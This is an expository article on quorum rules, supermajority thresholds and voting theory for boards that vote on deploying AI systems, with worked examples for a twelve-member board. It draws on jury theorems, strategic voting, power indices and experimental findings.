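# Quorum and supermajority rules for boards that authorise AI deployment

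## What does a quorum rule for a deployment vote consist of?

A deployment vote is a board's decision on whether a developer may put an AI system into use. The board's voting members are called governors, and the system stays out of use unless enough of them approve it. Where a mistaken release could do serious harm, the board's charter may require a supermajority, meaning any threshold above one half, instead of a simple majority. It may also set a meeting quorum, the number of governors who must be present for a vote to be valid. Few AI boards have published such rules, so most knowledge of how these rules work comes from parliaments, courts and the mathematical theory of voting.

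"Two-thirds of the board must agree" sounds like a complete rule, but it leaves a good deal open. As the legal scholar Vermeule argued in *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), a voting rule needs both a multiplier, such as a half or two-thirds, and something to multiply. One of his examples is the US Senate's vote on the Twelfth Amendment. The Senate had 34 members, of whom 22 voted for the amendment and 10 against, with no vote on record for the other two. The Constitution asks for two-thirds. Two-thirds of the 32 who voted, rounded up, is 22, and the amendment passes. Two-thirds of the 34 members is 23, and it fails. (The amendment is part of the Constitution today, so the smaller base prevailed.)

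### The parts of the rule

The threshold is the number or share of yes votes needed for approval. The base is the group from which the share is calculated, and it can matter more than the share. Vermeule gives the example of a 100-member body with a quorum of 51, where only the minimum attends. A simple majority of those voting is 26. Raising the share to two-thirds increases that to 34. Keeping a simple majority but changing the base to all members increases it to 51, so everyone present must vote yes.

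Drafters often leave the base unclear, meaning the group whose majority is required. Alabama's constitution requires "a majority of each house" to vote for a bill, and a justice of the state's supreme court found three possible meanings in the phrase. In a house of 105, it could mean a majority of all members, which is always 53 yes votes. It could mean a majority of those present, which is 27 when 53 attend. Or it could mean a majority of those who vote, so a bill could pass by ten votes to five while the other 38 members present abstained.

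Those readings differ in how they count a member who attends but does not vote. Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, distinguish four things a voter can do: vote yes, vote no, abstain, or stay at home. If the base for the majority is all seats, abstaining and staying at home both have the effect of a no. If the base is everyone present, only abstaining does. If the base is the votes cast, neither does. Laruelle and Valenciano also describe a base that includes absentees but excludes abstainers, though they know of no parliament that has used it.

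Felsenthal and Machover found in *Misreporting rules* (2001) that introductory textbooks widely misstate the voting rules of the US legislature and the UN Security Council. In *Models and Reality* (2002), they complained that even scholars of voting power describe these bodies as if abstention were not a separate choice.

A meeting quorum is a different kind of requirement because it depends on how many people take part, not how they vote. Parliaments set it at very different levels. Laruelle and Valenciano report a quorum of half the members in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives and 40 out of 650 in the British House of Commons.

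The last part of the rule is what happens when no valid vote takes place. The natural default for a deployment vote is that the system stays out of use, but a charter has to specify this. If it instead treated a month's silence from the board as consent, governors could approve a system by never meeting. A charter should also specify whether a failed meeting closes the matter, as a valid rejection might, or whether the chair can call another one.

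### A board of twelve

Suppose a board has twelve governors with one vote each. This example is small enough to show what each part of the rule does.

Under a seat count, approval requires eight yes votes out of all twelve seats, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Under an attendance count, approval requires at least two-thirds of the votes cast at a meeting of at least seven governors. The table assumes that everyone who attends votes yes or no.

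| Governors present | Yes votes needed, seat count | Yes votes needed, attendance count | No votes that block, attendance count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | no valid vote | no valid vote | none needed |
| 7 | 8 (out of reach) | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

When eleven or twelve governors attend, both rules require eight yes votes. At lower attendance, the seat count still requires eight, but the attendance count requires fewer. At a meeting of seven, five governors can approve a deployment under the attendance count. Under the seat count, the same five are just enough to block any deployment, because only seven possible yes votes remain without them.

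The outcome of a vote can depend on whether the rule requires a majority of all members or only of those voting. In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, which Vermeule discusses, five of the eight available judges on a US appeals court voted to rehear a case before the full court. The court had ten judges and its rule required a majority of all of them, so the vote fell one short. If the rule had required a majority of those voting, the rehearing would have gone ahead.

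Small differences in wording also change the number of votes needed. Laruelle and Valenciano write all their thresholds as "more than" a given share. With that wording, a two-thirds seat count would require nine of twelve possible yes votes instead of eight, whatever the attendance. Under the attendance count, the requirement would rise from eight to nine at a full meeting and from six to seven at a meeting of nine, but would not change with seven, eight, ten or eleven present. The meeting quorum of seven has almost no effect under the seat count, because eight yes votes already require eight people. It only determines whether a meeting of seven can issue a valid rejection.

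Abstentions are a bigger problem when the quorum counts attendance. If seven governors attend and six abstain, a single yes is all of the votes cast and is enough to authorise deployment. Vermeule notes that one vote can also pass a statute in legislatures with the purest form of this rule. A charter can prevent this by forbidding abstention or by including abstainers in the total used to calculate the share of yes votes. It can also require a minimum number of yes votes, which Laruelle and Valenciano call an approval quorum. German and Hungarian referendums set theirs at a quarter of the electorate.

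India's parliament combines the two bases for most constitutional amendments, which need two-thirds of the members present and voting in each house and a majority of that house's total membership. For the twelve governors, the same formula would require seven yes votes when seven to ten attend and eight when eleven or twelve attend. Five votes could no longer approve a deployment, but not every absence would have the same effect as a no vote. Below, the board keeps its two original rules, and governors who attend vote yes or no.

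### Who can approve and who can block

A winning coalition is a group whose yes votes are enough to approve. Under the seat count, any eight governors form a winning coalition, but seven are not enough. Under the attendance count, eight governors also win whatever the other four do, but smaller groups can win if enough governors are absent.

Five governors are the smallest such group, and they win if exactly two opponents come and vote no. If three opponents come, the meeting has eight people and needs six yes votes, so the proposal fails. If only one comes, the meeting has six people, too few for a valid vote. When two opponents come and vote no, either could therefore have stopped the deployment by staying at home. Laruelle and Valenciano trace this to the quorum. If a rule only counts votes cast, voting no is never worse for an opponent than staying away, but if it also requires a minimum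 attendance, the better choice depends on what everyone else does.

A blocking minority is a group large enough to prevent approval. Under a seat count with n seats and a threshold of q, it needs n − q + 1 members, which here is 12 − 8 + 1 = 5. Those five can block by voting no, abstaining or not attending. Under the attendance count, five governors can also be sure of blocking, but only if they attend and vote no. If all five stay away, the remaining seven make a quorum and can approve by five votes to two, so blocking by absence alone takes six governors.

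A vote is pivotal when it changes the outcome, given how the others vote. Under the seat count, a governor's vote is pivotal when exactly seven of the other eleven governors vote yes. Under the attendance count, a governor's vote at a seven-person meeting is pivotal when exactly four of the other six vote yes.

### What a supermajority gives up

The classic formal case for simple majority is the mathematician Kenneth May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). May considered a group choosing between two options. He scored each voter as +1 for one option, −1 for the other and 0 for indifference, and scored the group's decision the same way (summarised in Hansen 2009, under the same title).

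The theorem shows that simple majority is the only rule that meets three conditions. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. Neutrality means that the rule treats the two options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. Positive responsiveness means that if an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins outright.

*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) gives a short proof that applies easily to the twelve governors. Suppose seven vote yes and five vote no, but "no" wins or ties under some rule that meets the three conditions.

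1. By neutrality and anonymity, "yes" must then win or tie whenever five governors vote yes and seven vote no.
2. Go back to the seven-to-five vote and let two yes voters change to no. "No" was already winning or tied and has gained support, so by positive responsiveness it now wins outright.
3. But the vote now stands at five yes and seven no, where "yes" was supposed to win or tie.

The contradiction means "yes" must win at seven to five. The same neutrality and anonymity conditions require an even split to be a tie.

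Under a threshold of eight, a vote of seven to five fails, so the rule must break at least one of the conditions. It satisfies anonymity, because every governor's vote has the same weight, and responsiveness, because an extra yes never hurts the proposal and the rule produces no ties. It breaks neutrality, because at a full meeting five no votes defeat seven yes votes, while five yes votes lose to seven no votes. Miller makes the general point in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) that a supermajority rule for changing the status quo favours the status quo.

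A board can keep neutrality if it accepts ties. Grossi, in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), states a version of the theorem in which extra support for an option must never hurt it but need not break a tie. Every rule that is anonymous, neutral and responsive in this weaker sense is a quota rule, under which an option wins if it reaches the quota and the result is a tie if neither option does. With a quota of eight, a seven-to-five vote would leave the board undecided. An undecided board leaves the system out of use, so the bias against deployment comes from this default as much as from the quota of eight.

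Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* reports that opponents of these rules have used May's theorem against them. Their objection to the tilt is strong when the options are two candidates for office, who have an equal claim to fair treatment. It seems weaker for a deployment vote, because a board that wrongly refuses a system can usually vote again next month but may be unable to undo the effects of a wrong approval. However, delay also harms people if the system would have done good.

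Which outcome a supermajority rule favours also depends on how the question is worded. If the twelve governors vote on whether to withdraw a system already in use, and the threshold stays at eight, any five of them can keep it running. A charter meant to make the board cautious therefore has to specify which outcome stands when a vote falls short.

May's theorem also makes no allowance for absence, since voters may be indifferent but all of them are counted. Meir, in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, complains that the great majority of research in the field assumes that everyone votes, when partial participation is the norm. One way to include a quorum is to write a separate rule for each possible number of voters, as *Self-consistency of voting implies majority vote* (2018) does. Below a set number there is no decision, and from that number upwards the majority decides.

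### Two ways to be wrong

A board can make two kinds of error. Wrongful approval is approving a system that the board should have kept out of use. Deadlock is failing to approve a system that deserved release, or failing to reach any valid decision. Raising the threshold makes wrongful approval less likely and deadlock more likely, but the risk of each error also depends on what has gone wrong among the board's governors.

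Capture is an outside party's control of a governor's vote through payment, threats, appointment or selectively presented evidence. Under the seat count, an outsider who wants a system released needs to capture at most eight governors, and fewer if some would have voted yes anyway. An outsider who wants to stop a rival's system needs to capture at most five. Raising the threshold increases the number of governors an outsider may need to capture to get a system approved and reduces the number needed to block one.

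Under a seat count, absences can only push the board towards deadlock, but under an attendance count they can also help a proposal pass. The board cannot act with fewer than seven governors present, but with exactly seven, five supporters can approve a system that the full board would have refused by seven votes to five. Vermeule uses Jeremy Bentham's term "intentional surprise" for deliberately exploiting such absences. In his extreme example, 51 members of a 100-member chamber are present and a measure passes by 26 to 25, although 74 members oppose it.

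That kind of surprise requires coordination. Governors who agree to vote as one form a bloc, which gives them no extra votes but lets them rely on each other's. A bloc of five always has a veto under the seat count. Under the attendance count, it has a veto whenever all five attend, and it can also wait for a meeting that only two of its opponents attend.

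## How high should the threshold be if every governor is honest?

Suppose all twelve governors attend, no outsider controls a vote and nobody coordinates. Each governor wants to release safe systems, meaning those that deserve release, and keep unsafe ones out. They can still be wrong, because the evidence about an AI system is incomplete and people misjudge it. The right threshold depends on how often governors err and how bad each kind of error is.

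### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result on this question is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under simple majority, a group with an odd number of members is then right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

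If each voter independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote among three voters is right 78.4% of the time, and one among eleven is right 92.2% of the time. If each voter's chance is below 50%, larger groups do worse.

A board of twelve can tie. The original theorem rules out ties by assuming an odd number of voters, but *An application of simple majority rule to a group* (2023) shows that the assumption is unnecessary. If a coin toss settles every six-to-six vote, twelve governors with p = 0.7 are right 92.2% of the time, exactly as often as eleven.

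Condorcet's theorem is about how often a majority decides correctly and doesn't account for how much harm its mistakes do. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) shows that simple majority is the best rule for equally skilled voters if both options are equally likely to be correct and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. It also derives the best rule when those conditions fail. The equal-harm condition fails in a deployment vote if releasing an unsafe system does more harm than holding back a safe one.

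### From costs to a threshold

Let n be the number of governors and k the number who vote yes. Each governor is right with probability p, whether the system is safe or unsafe.

1. If the system is safe, the yes votes are the correct ones. The chance of a particular pattern of k yes votes and n − k no votes is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).
2. If the system is unsafe, the yes votes are the mistakes, and the same pattern has a chance of (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k).
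3. Dividing the first chance by the second gives (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n). This ratio is how many times likelier the votes are if the system is safe than if it is unsafe.
4. Approval has the lower expected cost when that ratio is large enough to outweigh the danger of being wrong. The board should therefore approve if

(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n) ≥ R

Here R is the expected loss from deploying the system divided by the expected loss from refusing it, both calculated from the probability before the vote that the system is unsafe. If four in five systems that reach the board are safe, and deploying an unsafe one causes forty times as much loss as refusing a safe one, then R = (0.2 × 40)/(0.8 × 1) = 10.

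This is Nitzan and Paroush's rule for equally skilled voters, rearranged to give a number of yes votes. The table applies it to the twelve governors with p = 0.7. All figures for this board are calculated from assumed numbers.

| Threshold | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Best threshold if R is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88.2% | 3.9% | 1 and 5.4 |
| 8 | 72.4% | 0.95% | 5.4 and 29.6 |
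| 9 | 49.3% | 0.17% | 29.6 and 161 |
| 10 | 25.3% | 0.02% | 161 and 879 |
| 11 | 8.5% | 0.002% | 879 and 4,784 |
| 12 | 1.4% | 0.00005% | 4,784 and 26,045 |

Raising the threshold from seven to eight stops another 2.9% of unsafe systems, but also another 15.8% of safe ones. The second figure is about 5.4 times the first, so the increase is worthwhile if R is above 5.4. If wrongly refusing one safe system counts as a loss of 1 and R is 10, the expected loss per system is 0.40 with a threshold of seven, 0.30 with eight and 0.42 with nine. If R is above 26,045, even twelve yes votes don't justify approval.

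The best threshold falls as governors become more accurate. With R still at 10, it is nine votes if each governor is right 60% of the time, eight at 70% and seven at 80%. At 55% the board should require unanimity, and at 54% even a unanimous vote does not justify approval. Nitzan and Paroush make the more general point that a decision-maker has no reason to consult advisers if the costs and prior probabilities outweigh everything the advisers could report.

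In this model, a supermajority therefore corrects for serious mistakes by people whose judgement is unreliable. A board that hired better evaluators could lower its threshold and still approve fewer unsafe systems and reject fewer safe ones. If each governor were 80% accurate, a board with a threshold of seven would approve 98.1% of safe systems and 0.39% of unsafe ones.

The rule also gives little support for requiring two-thirds on boards of every size. The votes enter the formula only as 2k − n, the margin of yes votes over no votes. With p = 0.7 and R = 10, a board of twelve needs eight yes votes, but a board of a hundred needs only 52. A large board with independent members has so much information that a narrow lead is strong evidence. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, derive supermajorities differently, from an inference about the preferences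 of people who have not yet voted.

The formula is hard to use because a board can only guess at p and R. It rarely learns whether a system it refused was safe, so it can't easily count its mistakes. Governors may also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the example, though, a wide range of values for R gives the same threshold, so governors who put R at 6 and at 25 would still agree on eight.

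The model assumes that governors examine the evidence, but doing so takes work. Teshima (2024), in *Delegating Decisions to Independent Committees*, studies members who have no interest in being right beyond their pay and who must make an effort to learn anything. They make that effort only if their judgement may change the outcome. This is most likely under simple majority, because more combinations of the other votes leave the decision open. Among a governor's eleven colleagues, 462 combinations of votes make her vote decisive under a threshold of seven, 330 under eight and one under unanimity. Teshima finds that the best rule is closer to simple majority when it accounts for the cost of motivating members than when it only minimises bad decisions.

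### Governors with different abilities

Equal votes are best only if governors are equally good judges. Nitzan and Paroush's main theorem gives each voter a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A governor who is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time. One expert should decide alone only if her weight exceeds everyone else's combined. If she has eleven colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, and wrongly approving a deployment is as harmful as wrongly refusing one, she would have to be right more than 99.99% of the time.

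Few boards could set such weights sensibly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, note that the people drafting a charter may choose the rule before they know who will sit on the board, or may need to keep votes confidential. Equal votes are a reasonable choice in both cases.

Another complication, which matters more for a supermajority, is that a governor may recognise unsafe systems more reliably than safe ones, for instance because she votes no whenever she has a doubt. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derive the best rule for the general case in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give an explicit formula that allows for such differences in reliability.

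Suppose each of the twelve governors is cautious and votes yes on 60% of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones. A yes vote is six times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, while a no vote is much weaker evidence. With R = 10, the best threshold is five out of twelve, which approves 94.3% of safe systems and 0.43% of unsafe ones. A threshold of eight would approve almost no unsafe systems but would reject 56% of safe ones.

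If each governor already allows for the danger when deciding how to vote, a high threshold allows for it a second time. A charter can avoid this by specifying the question governors must answer. A high threshold suits a vote on whether the system is more likely safe than unsafe. The threshold should be lower if governors vote on whether the system is safe enough to release given what could go wrong, because their votes then already reflect how harmful a mistake would be.

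### When governors read the same report

Independence is the least realistic assumption so far. Twelve governors may all rely on the same safety report, and if its tests missed a dangerous capability, the governors will tend to make the same mistake, even if nobody designed the report to sway them.

In Condorcet's model, the facts of the case influence each juror separately. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) instead assumes that the facts influence a shared body of evidence, which is all the jurors see. As the jury grows, the majority gets better at reading the evidence, but its chance of a correct verdict approaches, and never exceeds, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

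Suppose, for example, that the report is right 75% of the time, and each governor interprets it correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A governor is right if she reads an accurate report correctly or misreads a misleading one, so her overall accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, the same as before.

| Threshold of eight, p = 0.7 | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
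|---|---|---|
| Twelve independent judgements | 72.4% | 0.95% |
| One shared report | 74.7% | 24.9% |
| Two independent reports, six governors on each | 58.5% | 8.7% |

When governors rely on one shared report, the board approves about 26 times as many unsafe systems as it would with independent judgements, even though no governor is less accurate. Almost all of those approvals happen because most governors correctly read a misleading report. The correlation between any two governors' errors is 0.57. The share of correct votes among the twelve governors varies from case to case as much as it would with about 1.6 independent votes.

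Raising the threshold is a poor remedy. A unanimity rule would still approve 7.1% of unsafe systems in this case, and only 21.2% of safe ones. A favourable report is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, so the votes can never provide stronger evidence of safety than three to one. With R = 10, no number of yes votes would justify deployment. Two independent favourable reports raise the limit to nine to one, which is still too low, and three raise it to 27 to one, which is enough.

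On these numbers, adding a third independent evaluation would improve the board's decisions more than requiring four more votes. The example probably overstates the case against large boards, because governors also bring their own knowledge and can ask for more tests. But a charter that requires eight votes out of twelve without specifying where the evidence comes from omits much of what determines the error rate.

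### Why a governor might vote against her own evidence

So far, each governor has voted for whichever option her own evidence favours, which game theorists call sincere or informative voting. Voting this way can be a mistake, even for an honest governor.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) made the point about criminal juries. In its model, requiring unanimity to convict can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, although many people expect it to protect innocent defendants while acquitting more guilty ones. For the board, "convict" corresponds to "deploy" and "innocent" to "unsafe". We return to independent evidence with p = 0.7 and R = 10, and suppose that deployment requires all twelve votes.

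1. A governor's evidence suggests the system is unsafe. Under unanimity, her vote is pivotal only if the other eleven have voted yes.
2. If the others vote sincerely, eleven yes votes mean eleven favourable pieces of evidence against her one unfavourable piece. Together they are (7/3)^10, or about 4,784, times likelier for a safe system than for an unsafe one. That is far above R, so she does better by voting yes.
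3. Every other governor can reason in the same way. But if they all voted yes whatever they had seen, their votes would tell her nothing, and she would have only her own unfavourable evidence to go on. She would then do better by voting no.
4. The model settles between these two extremes. Governors with favourable evidence vote yes, and those with unfavourable evidence sometimes vote yes, at exactly the rate that leaves each of them indifferent. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only her own.

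To find that rate, call it σ. A governor votes yes on a safe system with probability s = p + (1 − p)σ, and on an unsafe one with probability u = (1 − p) + pσ. A governor with unfavourable evidence is indifferent when

(s/u)^(n − 1) × (1 − p)/p = R

For the twelve governors, σ is about 0.48, so a governor who sees unfavourable evidence still votes to approve almost half the time. With this strategic voting, a unanimous board approves s^12 of the safe systems, or 12.8%, and u^12 of the unsafe ones, or 0.41% (about one in 240). If every governor voted sincerely, it would approve about one unsafe system in 1.9 million.

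The comparison with a lower threshold depends on R.

| R | Best threshold | Safe / unsafe approved, best threshold | Safe / unsafe approved, unanimity with strategic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 88.2% / 3.9% | 32.6% / 6.1% |
| 5.5 | 8 | 72.4% / 0.95% | 17.7% / 1.09% |
| 10 | 8 | 72.4% / 0.95% | 12.8% / 0.41% |

In all three rows, unanimity refuses more safe systems, which is the usual worry about deadlock. In the first two it also approves more unsafe ones, which it is meant to prevent. In the third it approves fewer unsafe systems but refuses 87% of the safe ones, and its expected loss is 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a threshold of eight and 0.80 for refusing every system without a vote.

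Adding governors doesn't solve the problem if the board requires unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a jury that must be unanimous may even become more likely to convict an innocent defendant as it gets larger. With R = 2, a board of six that requires unanimity approves 5.3% of unsafe systems, a board of twelve approves 6.1%, and the figure approaches 6.7% as the board grows. In their model, both error rates approach zero as the board grows if approval requires any fixed share of the votes short of unanimity.

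### Which threshold makes sincere voting sensible?

By the same reasoning, governors should vote with their evidence when the threshold is eight. A governor is pivotal when seven of the other eleven vote yes. If her own evidence is unfavourable, the count is seven favourable to five unfavourable and the ratio is 5.4, which is below R = 10, so she should vote no. If her evidence is favourable, the count is eight to four and the ratio is 29.6, so she should vote yes.

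If the threshold is seven or nine instead of eight, some governors should vote against their own evidence. At nine, a governor with unfavourable evidence is pivotal when the evidence is eight to four in favour, counting her own. She should vote yes to make up for a threshold that is too high. At seven, a governor with favourable evidence is pivotal when the evidence is seven to five in favour, and she should vote no because the threshold is too low.

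Austen-Smith and Banks proved the general result in 1996. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich summarise it, if members are equally competent and share the same goals, sincere voting is rational exactly when the threshold is the best one for sincere voters. A charter that sets this threshold lets governors vote according to what they believe without guessing what everyone else knows.

The result weakens when abilities differ. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a two-member committee with one perfect expert and one nearly perfect member, where one answer is slightly more probable in advance. The best rule with equal votes is to follow the members when they agree and choose the more probable answer when they don't. The second member can then improve the committee's decisions by always voting for the less probable answer, because this leaves the decision to the expert. If the threshold isn't the best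 one available, at least one of the least competent members has a reason to vote against her own judgement.

Specialisation produces a similar effect. *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee* (Name Correa and Yildirim, 2020) models a panel on which each expert can assess only one aspect of a proposal but cares at least partly about the other aspects. On an AI board, one governor might understand cyberattacks and another biological weapons. Each votes yes if her own aspect scores above a cutoff. The more yes votes a rule requires, the lower she sets her cutoff, because her vote decides the outcome only if many colleagues have found their own aspects satisfactory.

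In Name Correa and Yildirim's model, specialists vote sincerely at one particular threshold. With twelve members whose assessments are as likely to be good as bad, that threshold is 6.5, so requiring eight votes already makes them somewhat more lenient. Specialists who care mostly about their own aspect of the proposal adjust less. This leniency could be dangerous in a deployment vote, because good results on eleven aspects may not make up for a serious risk on the twelfth. Name Correa and Yildirim rule out this case by scoring a proposal on its average quality.

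### Talking before the vote

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors vote without speaking to each other, but a real board would discuss the evidence first. Suppose the governors hold a straw poll, a non-binding vote in which each reports which way her evidence points. If they all put R at 10 and report truthfully, they will all vote yes after eight or more favourable reports and no after seven or fewer. The board then approves 72.4% of safe systems and 0.95% of unsafe ones, whether the formal threshold is seven, eight or twelve.

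Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) makes this kind of argument for unanimity. He adds limited communication to the jury model in one version and the possibility of a mistrial in another. For each version, he identifies conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

If a jury must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and a split vote leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote to convict can be pivotal in two ways. It can secure a conviction when all the others favour one, or prevent an acquittal when all the others oppose conviction. The second possibility gives her a reason to take evidence of innocence seriously. A board could copy this by requiring agreement to reject as well as to approve, and by following a split vote with more testing and a new vote. Coughlan's mistrial argument doesn't apply to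 a charter under which anything short of unanimity is a final refusal.

The defence from communication depends on governors wanting the same thing. Suppose eleven of them put R at 10 and want eight favourable reports before they approve, while the twelfth puts it at 40 and wants nine. Under a threshold of eight, she can't stop the others. She may report favourable evidence as unfavourable, because her report matters only when it would bring the total to eight, which she considers too few. Under unanimity she has a veto, so she doesn't need to hide anything. But one of the other eleven then has a reason to report unfavourable evidence as favourable, to raise the total from eight to the nine she wants.

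Coughlan found that truthful sharing breaks down in the standard jury model if members might still disagree after seeing all the evidence. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) shows that this result depends on how the model represents information. When the model accounts for how consistent the pieces of evidence are with each other, members can share everything truthfully in many cases where they might still disagree after doing so.

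Austen-Smith and Feddersen reached a less favourable conclusion about unanimity in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006). They found that unanimity supports full sharing of information only if everyone knows that all members have the same preferences, whereas majority rule can support full sharing in some cases where members are unsure of each other's preferences. Feddersen had already suggested in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had thought.

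Gerardi and Yariv found in *Deliberative Voting* (2007) that if members can talk freely before voting, the same set of outcomes is possible in equilibrium under every threshold that leaves no single member able to decide the matter alone. For the twelve governors, that covers any threshold from two to eleven. The result does not predict which of these outcomes a board will reach, so the same board could still settle on a good outcome under one threshold and a bad one under another. But it does suggest that the choice between seven, eight and nine matters less for a board that talks openly than the earlier tables imply.

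None of this corrects errors in evidence that the governors share. Discussion can pool what they know separately, but if all twelve rely on the same misleading report, what they tell each other will be misleading even if each governor summarises it accurately.

### What people do in experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people chose between two options, one of which stood for conviction, and each person received private information about which was correct. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed unanimity, and some could deliberate before voting.

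Under unanimity, a large fraction of voters chose to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. But groups produced fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, and the theory had predicted more.

Under unanimity, small departures from the predicted behaviour have a large effect on the result, because one vote is enough to prevent a conviction. This may explain why individual behaviour could come close to the theory while group results did not. In a group of six with information that is right 70% of the time and with R = 1, a person with evidence of innocence votes to convict 65% of the time in equilibrium. Unanimity then convicts 18.6% of the innocent, compared with 7.0% when four votes are enough. If people with evidence of innocence vote to convict only 50% of the time, unanimity convicts 7.5%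 of the innocent.

This weakens the claim that unanimity causes more wrongful approvals in practice. It doesn't answer the objection that unanimity causes deadlock, because the extra no votes that protect innocent defendants would also block some correct convictions. It also shows that voters notice the incentive to vote against their own evidence, even in small groups facing an artificial problem.

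Goeree and Yariv (2011) ran the experiments closest to the board's situation, reported in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*. They tested a two-thirds rule alongside simple majority and unanimity, and varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests and whether they could talk before voting. When groups could not talk, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. Deliberation reduced these differences considerably and improved groups' decisions under every rule.

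That finding supports Gerardi and Yariv's theory and gives a board good reason to protect discussion as carefully as it sets the threshold. The improvement held even though some groups had conflicting interests, where Coughlan's model suggests that members would conceal information. However, laboratory groups decide problems with a known right answer for modest rewards. Experimenters also deliberately give each member different information, so members have more to tell each other than governors who have all read the same report.

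Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret, because nobody observes what a group would have decided without talking. *Can Words Get in the Way?* (2018) fits a model of US appeals courts in which judges communicate strategically before they vote, then uses it to estimate how often they would err without talking. Deliberation can reduce mistakes when judges tend to disagree beforehand or have imprecise information. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the data fit a range of assumptions about the judges' preferences and knowledge.

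## What can a blocking minority do?

If eight of the twelve governors must vote in favour of a deployment, any five can block it. They can use that power to stop an unsafe system, but also to bargain over unrelated matters or to keep a system running after its release. Their power depends on the threshold, and in 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to measure that power.

### From approving to blocking

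Coleman counted every possible pattern of yes and no votes and treated them all as equally likely. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule* (Leech 2002) describes the three measures that Coleman built on this count. The power to act is the share of all patterns that end in approval. A member's power to prevent action is the share of approving patterns that would fail if she alone changed her vote to no. Her power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that would pass if she alone changed her vote to yes.

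Twelve governors can vote in 2^12 = 4,096 ways. With a threshold of eight, 794 of these patterns pass a motion, so the board's power to act is 19.4%. A governor's vote is pivotal when exactly seven of her eleven colleagues vote yes, which happens in 330 combinations of their votes. Her power to prevent, the share of passing patterns she could block by switching to no, is therefore 330/794 = 41.6%. Her power to initiate, the share of failing patterns she could turn into passing ones by switching to yes, is 330/3,302 = 10.0%.

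| Threshold | Board's power to act | One governor's power to prevent | One governor's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38.7% | 29.1% | 18.4% |
| 8 | 19.4% | 41.6% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 7.3% | 55.2% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 69.6% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% |

*Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) points out that the two individual measures differ only under a supermajority. On a board of eleven with a threshold of six, both would be 24.6%. On the board of twelve, they differ even with a threshold of seven, because a six-to-six tie counts as a refusal.

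A higher threshold gives a governor a better chance of being able to stop the few proposals that would otherwise pass. It doesn't make her more powerful overall, because her vote decides the outcome less often.

During the 1943 negotiations that led to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where countries' votes have different weights, the United States wanted major decisions to need four-fifths of the votes, so that its own 33% could block them. John Maynard Keynes replied that the rule would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. The Americans prevailed, and the IMF's most important decisions now need 85% of the votes. In *Voting Power In The Governance Of The International Monetary Fund*, Leech calculates that at this level the largest members have almost no power on any measure, except that the United States can block everything. He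 concludes that the United States would gain influence if it supported simple majorities for all decisions.

### What these percentages leave out

The 19.4% power to act assumes that each member is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. Leech explains that this assumption reflects each member's right to vote either way and is not a prediction of how anyone will vote, so the figure does not predict how often the board will approve proposals. In the earlier example, where each governor is right 70% of the time and four in five systems are safe, the same board would approve 58% of all proposed systems.

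Real governors also tend to agree with some colleagues more than others. If the twelve differ only in how much evidence they demand, then whenever one votes yes, everyone who demands less evidence does too. When approval takes eight votes, the result therefore always matches the vote of the eighth governor, counting from the least demanding. A developer has to satisfy that governor and can ignore the four who demand more evidence, although Coleman's measures give all twelve the same power.

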